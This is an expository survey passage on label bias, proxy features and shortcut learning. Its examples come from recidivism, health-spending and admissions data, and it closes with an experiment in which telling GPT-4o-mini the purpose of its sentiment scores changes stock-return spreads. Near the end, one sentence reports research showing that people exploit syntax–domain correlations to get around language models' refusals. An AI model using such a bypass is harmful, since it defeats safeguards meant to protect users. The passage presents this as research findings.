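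Corollary 1 in the paper covers the cases where *b* is zero or has the opposite sign to *c*. In terms of correlations, analysts should leave out a feature that, given the other features, correlates with the target in one direction and with the intended outcome in the other. This rule is cautious because it misses some harmful features, namely those whose weight has the right sign but is more than twice as large as it should be.

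### Arrests, offending and neighbourhood

In the paper's main example, ordinary assumptions produce opposite signs. A court wants to know who will offend again, but its analysts can only use later arrests as the target. Arrests depend both on how much a person offends and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. The analysts already use past arrests as a feature and are considering whether to add neighbourhood.

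If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. That person is therefore likely to offend less in future too, but is still more likely to be arrested. Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two causes (here offending and policing), so among people with equal records, heavier policing tends to go with less offending.

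The paper's formulas show how large the effect can be. Every variable has a variance of 1, and neighbourhood has no effect on offending. Policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and earlier and later offending have a correlation of 0.4. The mean squared errors are then:

| Model trained on later arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
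| Same average prediction for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of offending worse than predicting the average for everyone. Rescaling the scores wouldn't fix this, because their correlation with offending also falls, from 0.16 to 0.03. The full model gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.37 and past arrests a weight of 0.08, whereas a model trained on offending would give them weights of −0.08 and 0.19. This is proxy exploitation, and developers can face a similar problem when they train a language model on a misstated reward.

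Neighbourhood may also affect offending directly. By the same formulas, the two correlations have opposite signs only if that effect is below about 0.09. But the model without neighbourhood predicts offending better until the effect reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. So the rule about signs would miss most of the cases in which dropping neighbourhood helps.

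Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies to support the assumption that arrests depend on where people live. Beckett and colleagues found that the concentration of police in parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding, and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for speeding. The case for dropping neighbourhood as a feature depends on how strongly it affects offending, which neither study establishes.

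The same reasoning applies to the lender whose branches differ in how strictly they record late payments. If two applicants have the same record, the one from the stricter branch has probably paid late less often.

None of this applies when the errors in the target are purely random. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in the preprint of the same title that if *Y*′ equals *Y* plus an error unrelated to any of the features, more features can only help. The error adds the same constant to everyone's expected target, so it cancels out when we compare the two models. An analyst who describes a target as "noisy" should therefore check whether the errors depend on anything the model uses.

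### Court and health records

The paper's first case study uses 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019, all with Black or non-Hispanic white defendants. The target is actual rearrest. The reduced model uses age and the number of past arrests, and the full model adds whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really offended again, so the researchers simulated it. They assigned each person a probability of offending whose log-odds were

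−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (heavily policed district)

They varied ρ, the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The reduced model had a higher AUC for predicting offending when ρ was negative, and the full model had a higher AUC when ρ was sufficiently positive.

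The rearrests are real, but the finding about offending follows from the assumed ρ. A court can't determine from the study whether to use location, but it can see which assumption that choice depends on.

The health case study includes a measure of the intended outcome. It reuses data from a well-known audit of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the next year's spending. The full model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The reduced model used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

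The reduced model found more high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it also selected more Black patients. This fits the theory because, among patients in similar health, past spending presumably reflects access to care more than need, and it is very useful for predicting future spending.

The health result is the stronger of the two because the researchers did not choose the relationship between need and the features. However, the records are synthetic approximations of the original patients' data, and a count of chronic diseases is only one measure of need. The researchers also removed all 22 predictors together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

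### Features that reveal a group

The theorem requires knowing the intended outcome, which the analysts do not know. As a practical substitute, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose asking experts what should count and giving the model only that information. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created a biased target by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5.

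One set of models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Another used language models' ratings on 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, that the researchers drew up with admissions staff. A third used both. The embeddings, alone or combined with the criteria, predicted the biased scores better, while the criteria alone predicted the original scores better.

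Isley and colleagues explain this with the earlier theorem. If the criteria cover everything the officers consider, the rest of the file is unrelated to the true score among applicants who are equal on the criteria. In the notation above, *b* is zero for every other feature, so a biased target can only give those features weight they shouldn't have.

The researchers also measured how much of the bias reached the predictions. They rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the scores. They prove that

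bias in predictions = bias without the added label bias + (label advantage of men over women) × (effect of the rewriting on how male the features look)

The last factor is the average change in the probability that an application with those features comes from a man. For the embeddings it was 0.91. If men gain one point in the labels and women lose one, the advantage is two points, and by the formula 1.82 of those points carry over to the predictions. At the largest bias, the embedding models left almost no women in the top 20% of applicants. Removing gender cues from the text before making the embeddings didn't solve the problem, since a model could still infer gender with an AUC of 0.81. Inferring gender from the criteria gave an AUC of only 0.62, and the male and female versions of an application got nearly the same score.

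The test favoured the criteria, because the officers whose scores served as the truth had helped to write the criteria. An employer who can't say what makes a good candidate would probably gain less. The approach also works only against bias based on applicants' group membership. When the researchers instead added points for economics, business and engineering majors, which were among the criteria, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

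Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added label bias to their datasets. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable original label for whom the model also predicts one. In a dataset on income, the features identify gender with an AUC of 0.93, and changing every woman's favourable label to unfavourable in training raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.55. In a dataset on employment, the features identify ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, and making the same change for the disadvantaged ethnic group raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. This small gap understates the harm, because the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well, presumably because the features did not separate the groups well enough to confine the damage to one of them.

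### Larger gaps than the labels contain

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, start from the opposite case, in which nothing is wrong with the labels. They define total variation as the difference between two groups' averages, and introduced total variation as the amount by which the gap in the predictions exceeds the gap in the labels:

introduced total variation = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

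The loss function can introduce a gap. In one hiring example, a model uses only applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a test. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% studied statistics, and the shares are reversed for the women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is 0.51 for a mathematician and 0.49 for a statistician. The average predictions for men and women differ by 0.012, the same as the gap in actual outcomes, so the model introduces no additional gap. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no answer and 0 for a right one, so the best answer is "pass" for every mathematician and "fail" for every statistician. The model then predicts "pass" for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, of which 0.588 is introduced. Both models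 use the same feature and rank the applicants in the same order, so the extra gap comes entirely from rounding the predictions to "pass" or "fail".

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that rounding a model's predictions can widen or hide a gap between groups. If 51% of men and 49% of women were hired in the past, a model that predicts from gender alone and rounds at 50% will recommend every man and no woman. Past hiring accounts for 2 points of the resulting 100-point gap, and rounding adds the other 98. If two groups instead have chances of 60% and 90%, rounding hides the gap because both are above the cut-off. Plecko and Bareinboim found that rounding at 50% increased the differences between white and non-white defendants in recidivism data from Broward County, Florida. American law lets an employer defend some group differences as a business necessity, and they want regulators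 to specify whether that defence covers only the part of a gap inherited from past outcomes or also the part added by rounding.

The size of the effect depends on the threshold. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) gives an example from image recognition in which changing only the threshold reduced a measure of amplified bias from 0.040 to 0.001.

Ashurst and colleagues also ask which problems allow the best possible model to introduce a gap. They draw each problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A feature is requisite if it can still carry information about the target once the model has all the other features. If any loss function is allowed, an introduced gap is possible exactly when some requisite feature is statistically related to the protected attribute. Most useful features are probably related to sex or race in some way, so this criterion rules out very little.

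The second criterion applies to loss functions for which the best prediction is the expected outcome, such as squared error and cross-entropy (log loss). An introduced gap then requires two more things: the protected attribute must be missing from the features, and adding it must improve the predictions. In the hiring example, adding gender would not improve them, because gender carries no information about passing once the degree is known. The model's prediction for each degree is therefore right for both men and women, so the average prediction for each group matches that group's true average.

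### An unbiased target and a biased test

The music example in the same paper does meet the second criterion. A model uses the result of an initial test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the women and half of the men have high aptitude. Regardless of gender, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final test, so the labels contain no gender gap. The initial test is biased because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each gender pass it.

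A woman who failed the initial test may be one of the able women whom it missed, while a man who failed it certainly has low aptitude. Gender would therefore help the model interpret the result. Without it, the best the model can do is give the same prediction to everyone with the same result. Under squared error, the example's probabilities give these predictions:

| Initial test | Student | Without gender | With gender |
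|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Passed | Man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Failed | Woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Failed | Man | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Group average | Women | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Group average | Men | 0.520 | 0.500 |

Without gender as a feature, the average predictions differ by 0.04 although the outcomes don't differ. Adding gender removes this difference, as it must for any loss of this kind, because each prediction is then the expected outcome for people in that group with those features. The predictions therefore average to the group's true rate. Khani and Liang's correction of group averages works in the same way.

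This correction guarantees only group averages, and it lowers the predictions for some individuals. Women who passed the initial test get slightly lower predictions, and an able woman among them might reasonably object. Predictions for men who failed fall more, from 0.095 to 0.050.

It also covers only the predictions, not the decisions based on them. Suppose the school admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5. Whether or not the model uses gender, the school then admits everyone who passed the initial test and no one who failed it, so 47.5% of the women and 52.5% of the men get in. Using a cutoff of 0.5 amounts to using zero-one loss, and the gap of 0.05 returns. The school could avoid this by admitting each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction, but it would then turn away some strong applicants at random. The problem doesn't arise when the decision is itself a number,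 such as an insurance payout.

Isley and colleagues may have found such a gap in their admissions data. Before the researchers added bias to the labels, the embedding models scored the male version of an application about 0.64 points lower than the female version, although this estimate is imprecise. Models with more information about the applicants scored the two versions almost the same. The likely reason is that the embeddings left out relevant information that correlates with gender, so the models used gender cues in its place.

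To see how often such gaps arise, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables, 1,000 for each criterion. Of the models that met the criterion for arbitrary losses, 20% had an introduced gap above 0.01 under zero-one loss, and of those that met the stricter criterion, 16% had one under a loss that rewards expected values. These rates suggest that the examples are not rare exceptions, but they don't show how many deployed systems have the problem, because real data don't come from random graphs.

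### Whether to drop the feature or add it

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend dropping some features that predict the target well, while Ashurst and colleagues show that adding the protected attribute can remove a gap. Another example from Ashurst and colleagues helps show why these recommendations are compatible. Reviewers scoring job applicants give degrees in maths and statistics 5 points each, but they add a point for men and subtract one for women. Mathematicians are 80% male and statisticians 80% female.

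A model trained on these scores with only the degree as a feature gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, because the degree acts as a proxy for gender. The gap between men and women is 0.72, down from 2 in the reviewers' scores, so the model would pass a check for introduced total variation. If the analysts add gender, the model treats the degrees equally but gives every man 6 and every woman 4, which restores the reviewers' full bias. If they leave out both features, everyone gets 5, which is the correct score by assumption.

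The exclusion theorem gives the right answer in both this example and the music test. Here, the degree is unrelated to what applicants deserve, so *b* is zero and the analysts should drop the degree. In the music test, the target is the intended outcome, so *b* equals *c* and gender improves the predictions. The two cases differ in what is wrong with the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues assume that the target is biased. For their result on adding the attribute, Ashurst and colleagues assume that the target is sound and that the features either carry too little information or measure one group worse than another.

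Analysts may not be able to tell from a model whether its training decisions were biased or its features left out something relevant. Isley and colleagues discuss an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions were biased, but the researchers point out that a model trained on fair decisions could do the same if its features omitted something relevant to the job that correlates with gender.

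*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) distinguishes labels that are effects of the intended outcome from labels that are causes of it. Medical spending, for example, is partly an effect of illness. A label of this kind is biased if it still depends on group membership among people with the same true outcome, as when equally ill patients of different races spend different amounts. For the second kind, a lender might use missed payments in the first six months as a stand-in for later default. That label is biased if borrowers with the same early record later default at different rates depending on their group.

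The fairness criterion here is sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Adding group membership to a model usually improves sufficiency for the label it predicts, but if that label is biased, doing so can worsen sufficiency for the true outcome. In simulations with 10,000 cases each, models that passed the sufficiency test on a biased label failed it on the true outcome. If the label is unbiased and is an effect of the true outcome, a model that fails the test on the label also fails it on the outcome. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide a real difference. Several of the paper's other conclusions need further assumptions, which are left for later work to define.

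The main empirical test uses the same synthetic health records as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, covering 48,784 patient-years. A model that predicted spending without using race failed the test because, among patients with equal scores, white patients spent more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race made spending roughly equal at equal scores but widened the gap in chronic conditions. This is expected because Black patients had been spending less than their scores implied, so the correction lowers their scores even though they were already sicker than white patients with the same scores. An analyst who checked only spending would have concluded that adding race made the model fairer.

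Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of need. It probably isn't, because patients with less access to care may also have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap is wider than the one they found. Their method also needs at least one unbiased label to reveal a biased one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the intended outcome for a small sample of people. Even a sample too small to train a model on can be large enough to show whether a given feature helps or hurts.

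## Experiments on which features a learner uses

The formulas for weighting signals and leaving out features describe the best possible model for a given target, but a trained model may not match it. To test whether it does, researchers build datasets with a core feature, which the model should use, and a shortcut, which predicts the target in the training data but fails in other conditions. In Waterbirds, a popular image dataset of this kind, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The core feature is the bird, and the shortcut is the background of water or land, which matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

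Most of these experiments use neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function between layers. One such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied two properties of a feature separately. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. Each artificial example had two features, a core number and a shortcut number, and a feature's predictivity was the chance that its sign matched the label. The researchers spread both numbers across 100 inputs and multiplied each number by an amplification factor. A larger factor makes a feature more available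 without adding information.

The core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut's was never higher. The two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best rule therefore gives a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature, and using both features raises the best possible accuracy only from 90% to 90.7%. At a predictivity of 78%, the shortcut gets almost no weight. Amplifying a feature does not change the best rule's predictions, because the rule divides the feature's weight by 64 if the feature is 64 times larger.

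To measure feature use, the researchers ran each trained model on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers. The reliance score is 1 if the model's decisions follow the shortcut alone, −1 if they follow the core feature alone, and 0 if they follow both equally. Then

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Subtracting the second term matters because some reliance on a correlated feature is correct.

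When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer (ReLU or tanh) produced the bias, and further layers increased it. A credit score based on logistic regression has no hidden layer, so it should largely avoid this bias. A lender that uses a neural network can put all its columns on the same scale, but that may not be enough, because repeating a feature also amplifies it. Ten columns that all track neighbourhood could make neighbourhood more available than a single column on repayment.

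The researchers then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to classify pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Smiling had a similar effect on a network that learned to label celebrity photographs as "attractive".

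Hermann and colleagues inferred the effect of availability from what predictivity left unexplained, so these results alone don't prove that availability was the cause. They then tested this more directly and found that enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on mismatched images.

### Linear models and majority features

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is a measure of how much a training step on one case changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks it stays almost constant during training, which makes them easier to analyse. In a linear network, availability does not affect the network's relative sensitivity to the two features. In a ReLU network, sensitivity is greater for the feature with the larger value of

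amplification × μ

where μ is the feature's average distance from zero in each class, which rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to a μ of 1.04. So by this formula, the weaker feature wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses an approximate kernel and assumes that cases within a class differ very little. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

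The assumption of small differences within a class turns out to matter. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks whose training data form clusters, most of the data being in clusters that share a shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on the feature that identifies a cluster is

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

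Here π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. When *m* = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the weight is 0.47 for a cluster containing 45% of the data and 0.09 for one containing 5%. When σ² falls to 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The majority feature dominates only when the clusters are spread out, as they are in real data.

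The two papers use different standards, so this result does not contradict the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues measure departures from the optimal classifier, whereas the formula from Lim and colleagues is the best linear fit to the training data under squared error. A linear model can therefore make no error in weighting and still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut works for most of its training cases.

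The kernel also divides a network's output into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast training fits that component. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their features sooner. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar theorem for shortcuts that are both frequent and stronger than the core feature.

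Lim and colleagues tested the idea on real images by measuring how well a label aligns with the components that have the largest eigenvalues. In Waterbirds and in photographs of celebrities, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. However, the researchers had identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, so the test explains a preference they already knew about and does not show that the measure would find an unknown shortcut. They acknowledge that the measure can miss some shortcuts.

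### When the core feature is noisy

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, study noise in both features. In their training data, the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance *c*, and the shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance *s*. After training, conditions change and the shortcut becomes pure noise. The training loss is lowest when

weight on core feature = *s* / (*c* + *s*)

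and the shortcut gets the remaining weight. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.25, the core feature gets 0.2 and the shortcut 0.8. The mean squared error in training is then 0.2, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. This is the optimal weighting of two noisy signals, so the learner has made no mistake about its training data. The harm comes afterwards, when 80% of the weight rests on a feature that no longer carries information.

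One possible remedy is to keep the network's internal features and refit only its last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. This works if the network has represented the core feature well. In the example, suppose the network has built only one internal feature, with a weight of 0.2 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut. Multiplying it by 5 restores the full core weight but raises the shortcut's weight to 4, which adds noise with a variance of 4² × 0.25 = 4.

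The theorems in *Freeze then Train* make this precise for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. If the core noise is lower than the shortcut noise, the error after refitting is eventually at most 1 + *c*/*s* times the best possible. If the core noise is higher, the error has a lower bound that can grow in proportion to *c*/*s*. Ordinary training therefore reliably learns the core feature only when the core noise is lower than the shortcut noise.

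Ye and colleagues checked this on images that joined a photograph (the core feature) to a handwritten digit (the shortcut), flipping up to 20% of the labels for each. They started from a network already trained on other images and tested whether training it further improved accuracy after they refitted the last layer. Further training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the photographs had less noise than the digits, but lowered it by up to 12 points when they had more. In Waterbirds, where the shortcut noise was 5%, further training raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 1.8 points with no core noise and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. It began to reduce accuracy at 6% core noise, close to the level the theory predicts.

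A network can also under-use a feature that is the better predictor in the training data itself. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove this for a wide two-layer network trained with squared error. Each case consists of a core pattern, a shortcut pattern and noise. Every member of a class has the core pattern, but a small minority lack the usual shortcut. The noise-to-signal ratio *R* of a pattern is the standard deviation of its noise divided by the pattern's size. Early in training, for members of the majority,

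contribution of core feature ≤ √2 × *R* of shortcut / *R* of core feature

plus terms that vanish as the dataset and the number of inputs grow. The labels are 1 and −1, so a contribution of 1 would be enough for a correct prediction. Suppose *R* is 0.1 for the core feature and 0.01 for the shortcut. A rule based on the core feature alone would almost never misclassify anyone, yet its contribution is at most about 0.14.

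The loss function helps explain this. Squared error penalises a prediction of 0.9 for a case labelled 1, even though it is on the correct side of zero. The shortcut brings predictions for the majority closer to their labels, and its errors on a tiny minority add little to the average loss. Yang and colleagues argue that later training often doesn't correct the problem, because the loss on the majority is already close to zero and the network can memorise the minority.

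One experiment used coloured handwritten digits in five classes, where 99.5% of the training images in each class shared a colour. A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 20.1% accuracy on the test, about the same as guessing, and scored 0% on the group where it did worst.

### Simple features first

Noise is only one reason a learner may favor a shortcut. Neural networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit simple patterns before complex ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, isolate this effect with a noiseless label. Every input is 1 or −1, and the label is 1 exactly when the first two inputs differ. Neither of those two inputs predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most cases.

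The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority confidently, those cases barely change the weights, and the core pattern stays suppressed. With enough data to learn the core pattern if the shortcut were absent, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The proof assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

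Networks seem to learn the core pattern eventually if the shortcut fails on a fixed share of examples. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on similar patterns with a constant supply of new data. The networks learned the core pattern perfectly even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time, though much more slowly. By their calculation, a shortcut that matches the label with probability λ reduces the initial learning signal for the core pattern to 4λ(1−λ) of its normal strength, which is 36% when λ is 0.9 and 4% when λ is 0.99. With limited data, this delay results in a worse model. The networks also retained strong shortcuts after learning the core pattern, largely in separate groups of neurons.

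Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression to derive how much data a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to the core feature. In this framework, the learner favors the model with the smallest total number of bits, counting both the bits needed to describe the model and the extra bits its imperfect predictions add for each case. Suppose a shortcut model takes 500 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per case, while a core model takes 2,500 bits and adds 0.1. The shortcut model has the smaller total up to 2,000/0.4 = 5,000 cases, after which the core model does.

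One experiment used images of digits, labelled by whether the digit was above or below 5, with colour as a simple shortcut. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit, and they switched sooner when the colour was noisier. In a second experiment, the images contained small watermarks that predicted the label very well but required the network to memorise many patterns. More data made this network less robust, because it eventually switched from the digit to the watermarks. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

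Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each model by training networks on one feature at a time. The high correlation therefore shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when the features compete. Analysts cannot use this result to predict the switch without running experiments, and in practice the networks switched gradually.

### Biased labels with strong proxies

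In all these experiments, the labels were correct or had only random errors. Ceccon and colleagues added label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's training labels from favourable to unfavourable. The table shows results for the datasets not yet discussed. Proxy strength is the AUC for inferring group membership from the other features, and the gap is again the difference in true positive rate between groups.

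| Dataset and groups | Proxy strength | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
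| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The gap grew most in the datasets whose features best predicted group membership, as in the earlier comparison of income and employment data. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern is weak evidence by itself. For a stronger test, the researchers worked within single datasets, repeatedly removing the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute and retraining the model. As the proxies became weaker, the same label changes widened the gap less.

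The network in the X-ray experiment was not given gender or any similar variable as an input. It could infer gender almost perfectly from the image, and the biased labels made that information useful for predicting the target. Unlike a network that follows a shortcut because it is easy to extract, this one uses its features well for the target it was given, so weighting them better would reproduce the bias more faithfully.

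Collecting more data from the disadvantaged group doesn't fix biased labels. When no labels were changed, removing the whole group from the training data usually had little effect on the gap, although for gender in the income data the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The researchers suggest that leaving the group out could be better than including it when 20% of favourable labels are wrong. Their evidence for this is thin, because the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status, where it was 0.13.

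### Beyond built datasets

Researchers who build a dataset often make the shortcut extreme, with an amplification of 64 or a colour shared by 99.5% of a class, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens in deployed systems. Qiu and colleagues also found that the shortcuts in popular benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. Some methods for finding minority cases rely on the network learning the shortcut first, and they failed on datasets where the two features were closer in complexity.

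A bank or hospital also doesn't know how much weight each feature should get, which these experiments require. Pasting a bird onto another background doesn't change the bird, but moving to another neighbourhood may change a borrower's ability to repay. Neighbourhood can then be partly a shortcut and partly a cause, and no one knows the correct weight to compare with the model's. Marty and colleagues note that real features tend to overlap and interact, which their theory does not yet cover.

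Yang and colleagues tested a network under more ordinary conditions, using photographs in which nobody had planted a shortcut. The network often mistook frogs for insects, apparently because it associated green leaves with insects. Its accuracy was 96% overall but 81% for frogs in the minority group. To measure this, the researchers had to notice the leaves and then label the backgrounds by hand.

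Outsiders often don't know what data a large language model was trained on. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The researchers call their explanation speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, both now older models, because they couldn't confirm that the training data contained the correlation. They also didn't test models that reason step by step before answering.

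Making a model larger doesn't necessarily remove its simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that a large forecasting model chose the simpler of two possible continuations more consistently than smaller models did. The paper also attributes some of the models' robustness to this bias, so it isn't always a fault. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise found that the best degree of simplicity bias for CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, depends on the task.

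The choice of training data can reduce the bias in language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends the theory to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Its experiments used a small model to identify hard-to-learn examples, then included those examples more often when training a larger model. The larger model learned its features at a more even pace and predicted new text better.

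Better predictions do not show which features a model has stopped using. *SWEET* (2026) makes this point about methods for improving step-by-step reasoning, where an error caused by a shortcut at one step can carry through to the answer, making it hard to trace. A higher score might come from less reliance on the shortcut or from something unrelated. To tell which, researchers have to change the suspected feature while keeping the rest of the problem the same, and see whether the answer changes.

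## Experiments that tell a language model what its scores are for

Researchers can also hold the features fixed and change the objective. With a language model, they only need to add a sentence to the prompt, and any consistent change in the answers must come from that sentence. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) reports such an experiment on listed companies.

### One added sentence

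The researchers used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's latest results with investors. The companies belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For each firm and month from January 2022 to December 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the latest transcript and asked it to score the firm's business sentiment from −1 to 1. The goal-blind prompt contained nothing else of substance. The goal-aware prompt added one sentence saying that the score would later be used in a regression to predict the firm's stock return that month. The model never had to predict a return itself, and a description of sentiment shouldn't depend on how it will be used.

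GPT-4o-mini's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, 1 October 2023, so they could include the returns for the first 21 months of the sample but not for the last 15. Each month the researchers ranked the firms by score and calculated the long-short spread, the average return of the top fifth minus that of the bottom fifth.

| Prompt | Monthly spread before cutoff | Monthly spread after cutoff |
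|---|---|---|
| Goal-aware | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Goal-blind | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

Disclosing the purpose raised the spread by almost half before the cutoff but hardly at all afterwards. The spread was larger after the cutoff with or without disclosure, so the scores remained useful. The advantage from disclosure before the cutoff came entirely from the top fifth, which returned 0.661% a month with the purpose disclosed and 0.095% without.

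The significance tests on these spreads are one-sided: they count only evidence in the expected direction, which makes the 5% level easier to reach. A regression gives somewhat firmer evidence. It predicts returns from a firm's goal-blind rank and the change in rank that disclosure produced. Before the cutoff, the coefficient on the change was 0.682, with a standard error of 0.299. If I read the units correctly, a firm that rose 10 percentile points because of the added sentence earned about 0.07 percentage points more that month. After the cutoff, the coefficient was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.138. The difference between the periods is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

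The researchers also forecast each month's returns with a regression fitted only to earlier months. They measured accuracy as

1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of using the past average)

On this measure, the goal-aware scores lost 0.058 relative to the goal-blind scores after the cutoff, and went from usually forecasting better to forecasting worse. The spreads don't support a claim this strong, since the two prompts did equally well on them after the cutoff. This result also deserves less weight because the measure is a separate ratio for each firm and month, so a few cases in which the past average happened to be almost exactly right can dominate it.

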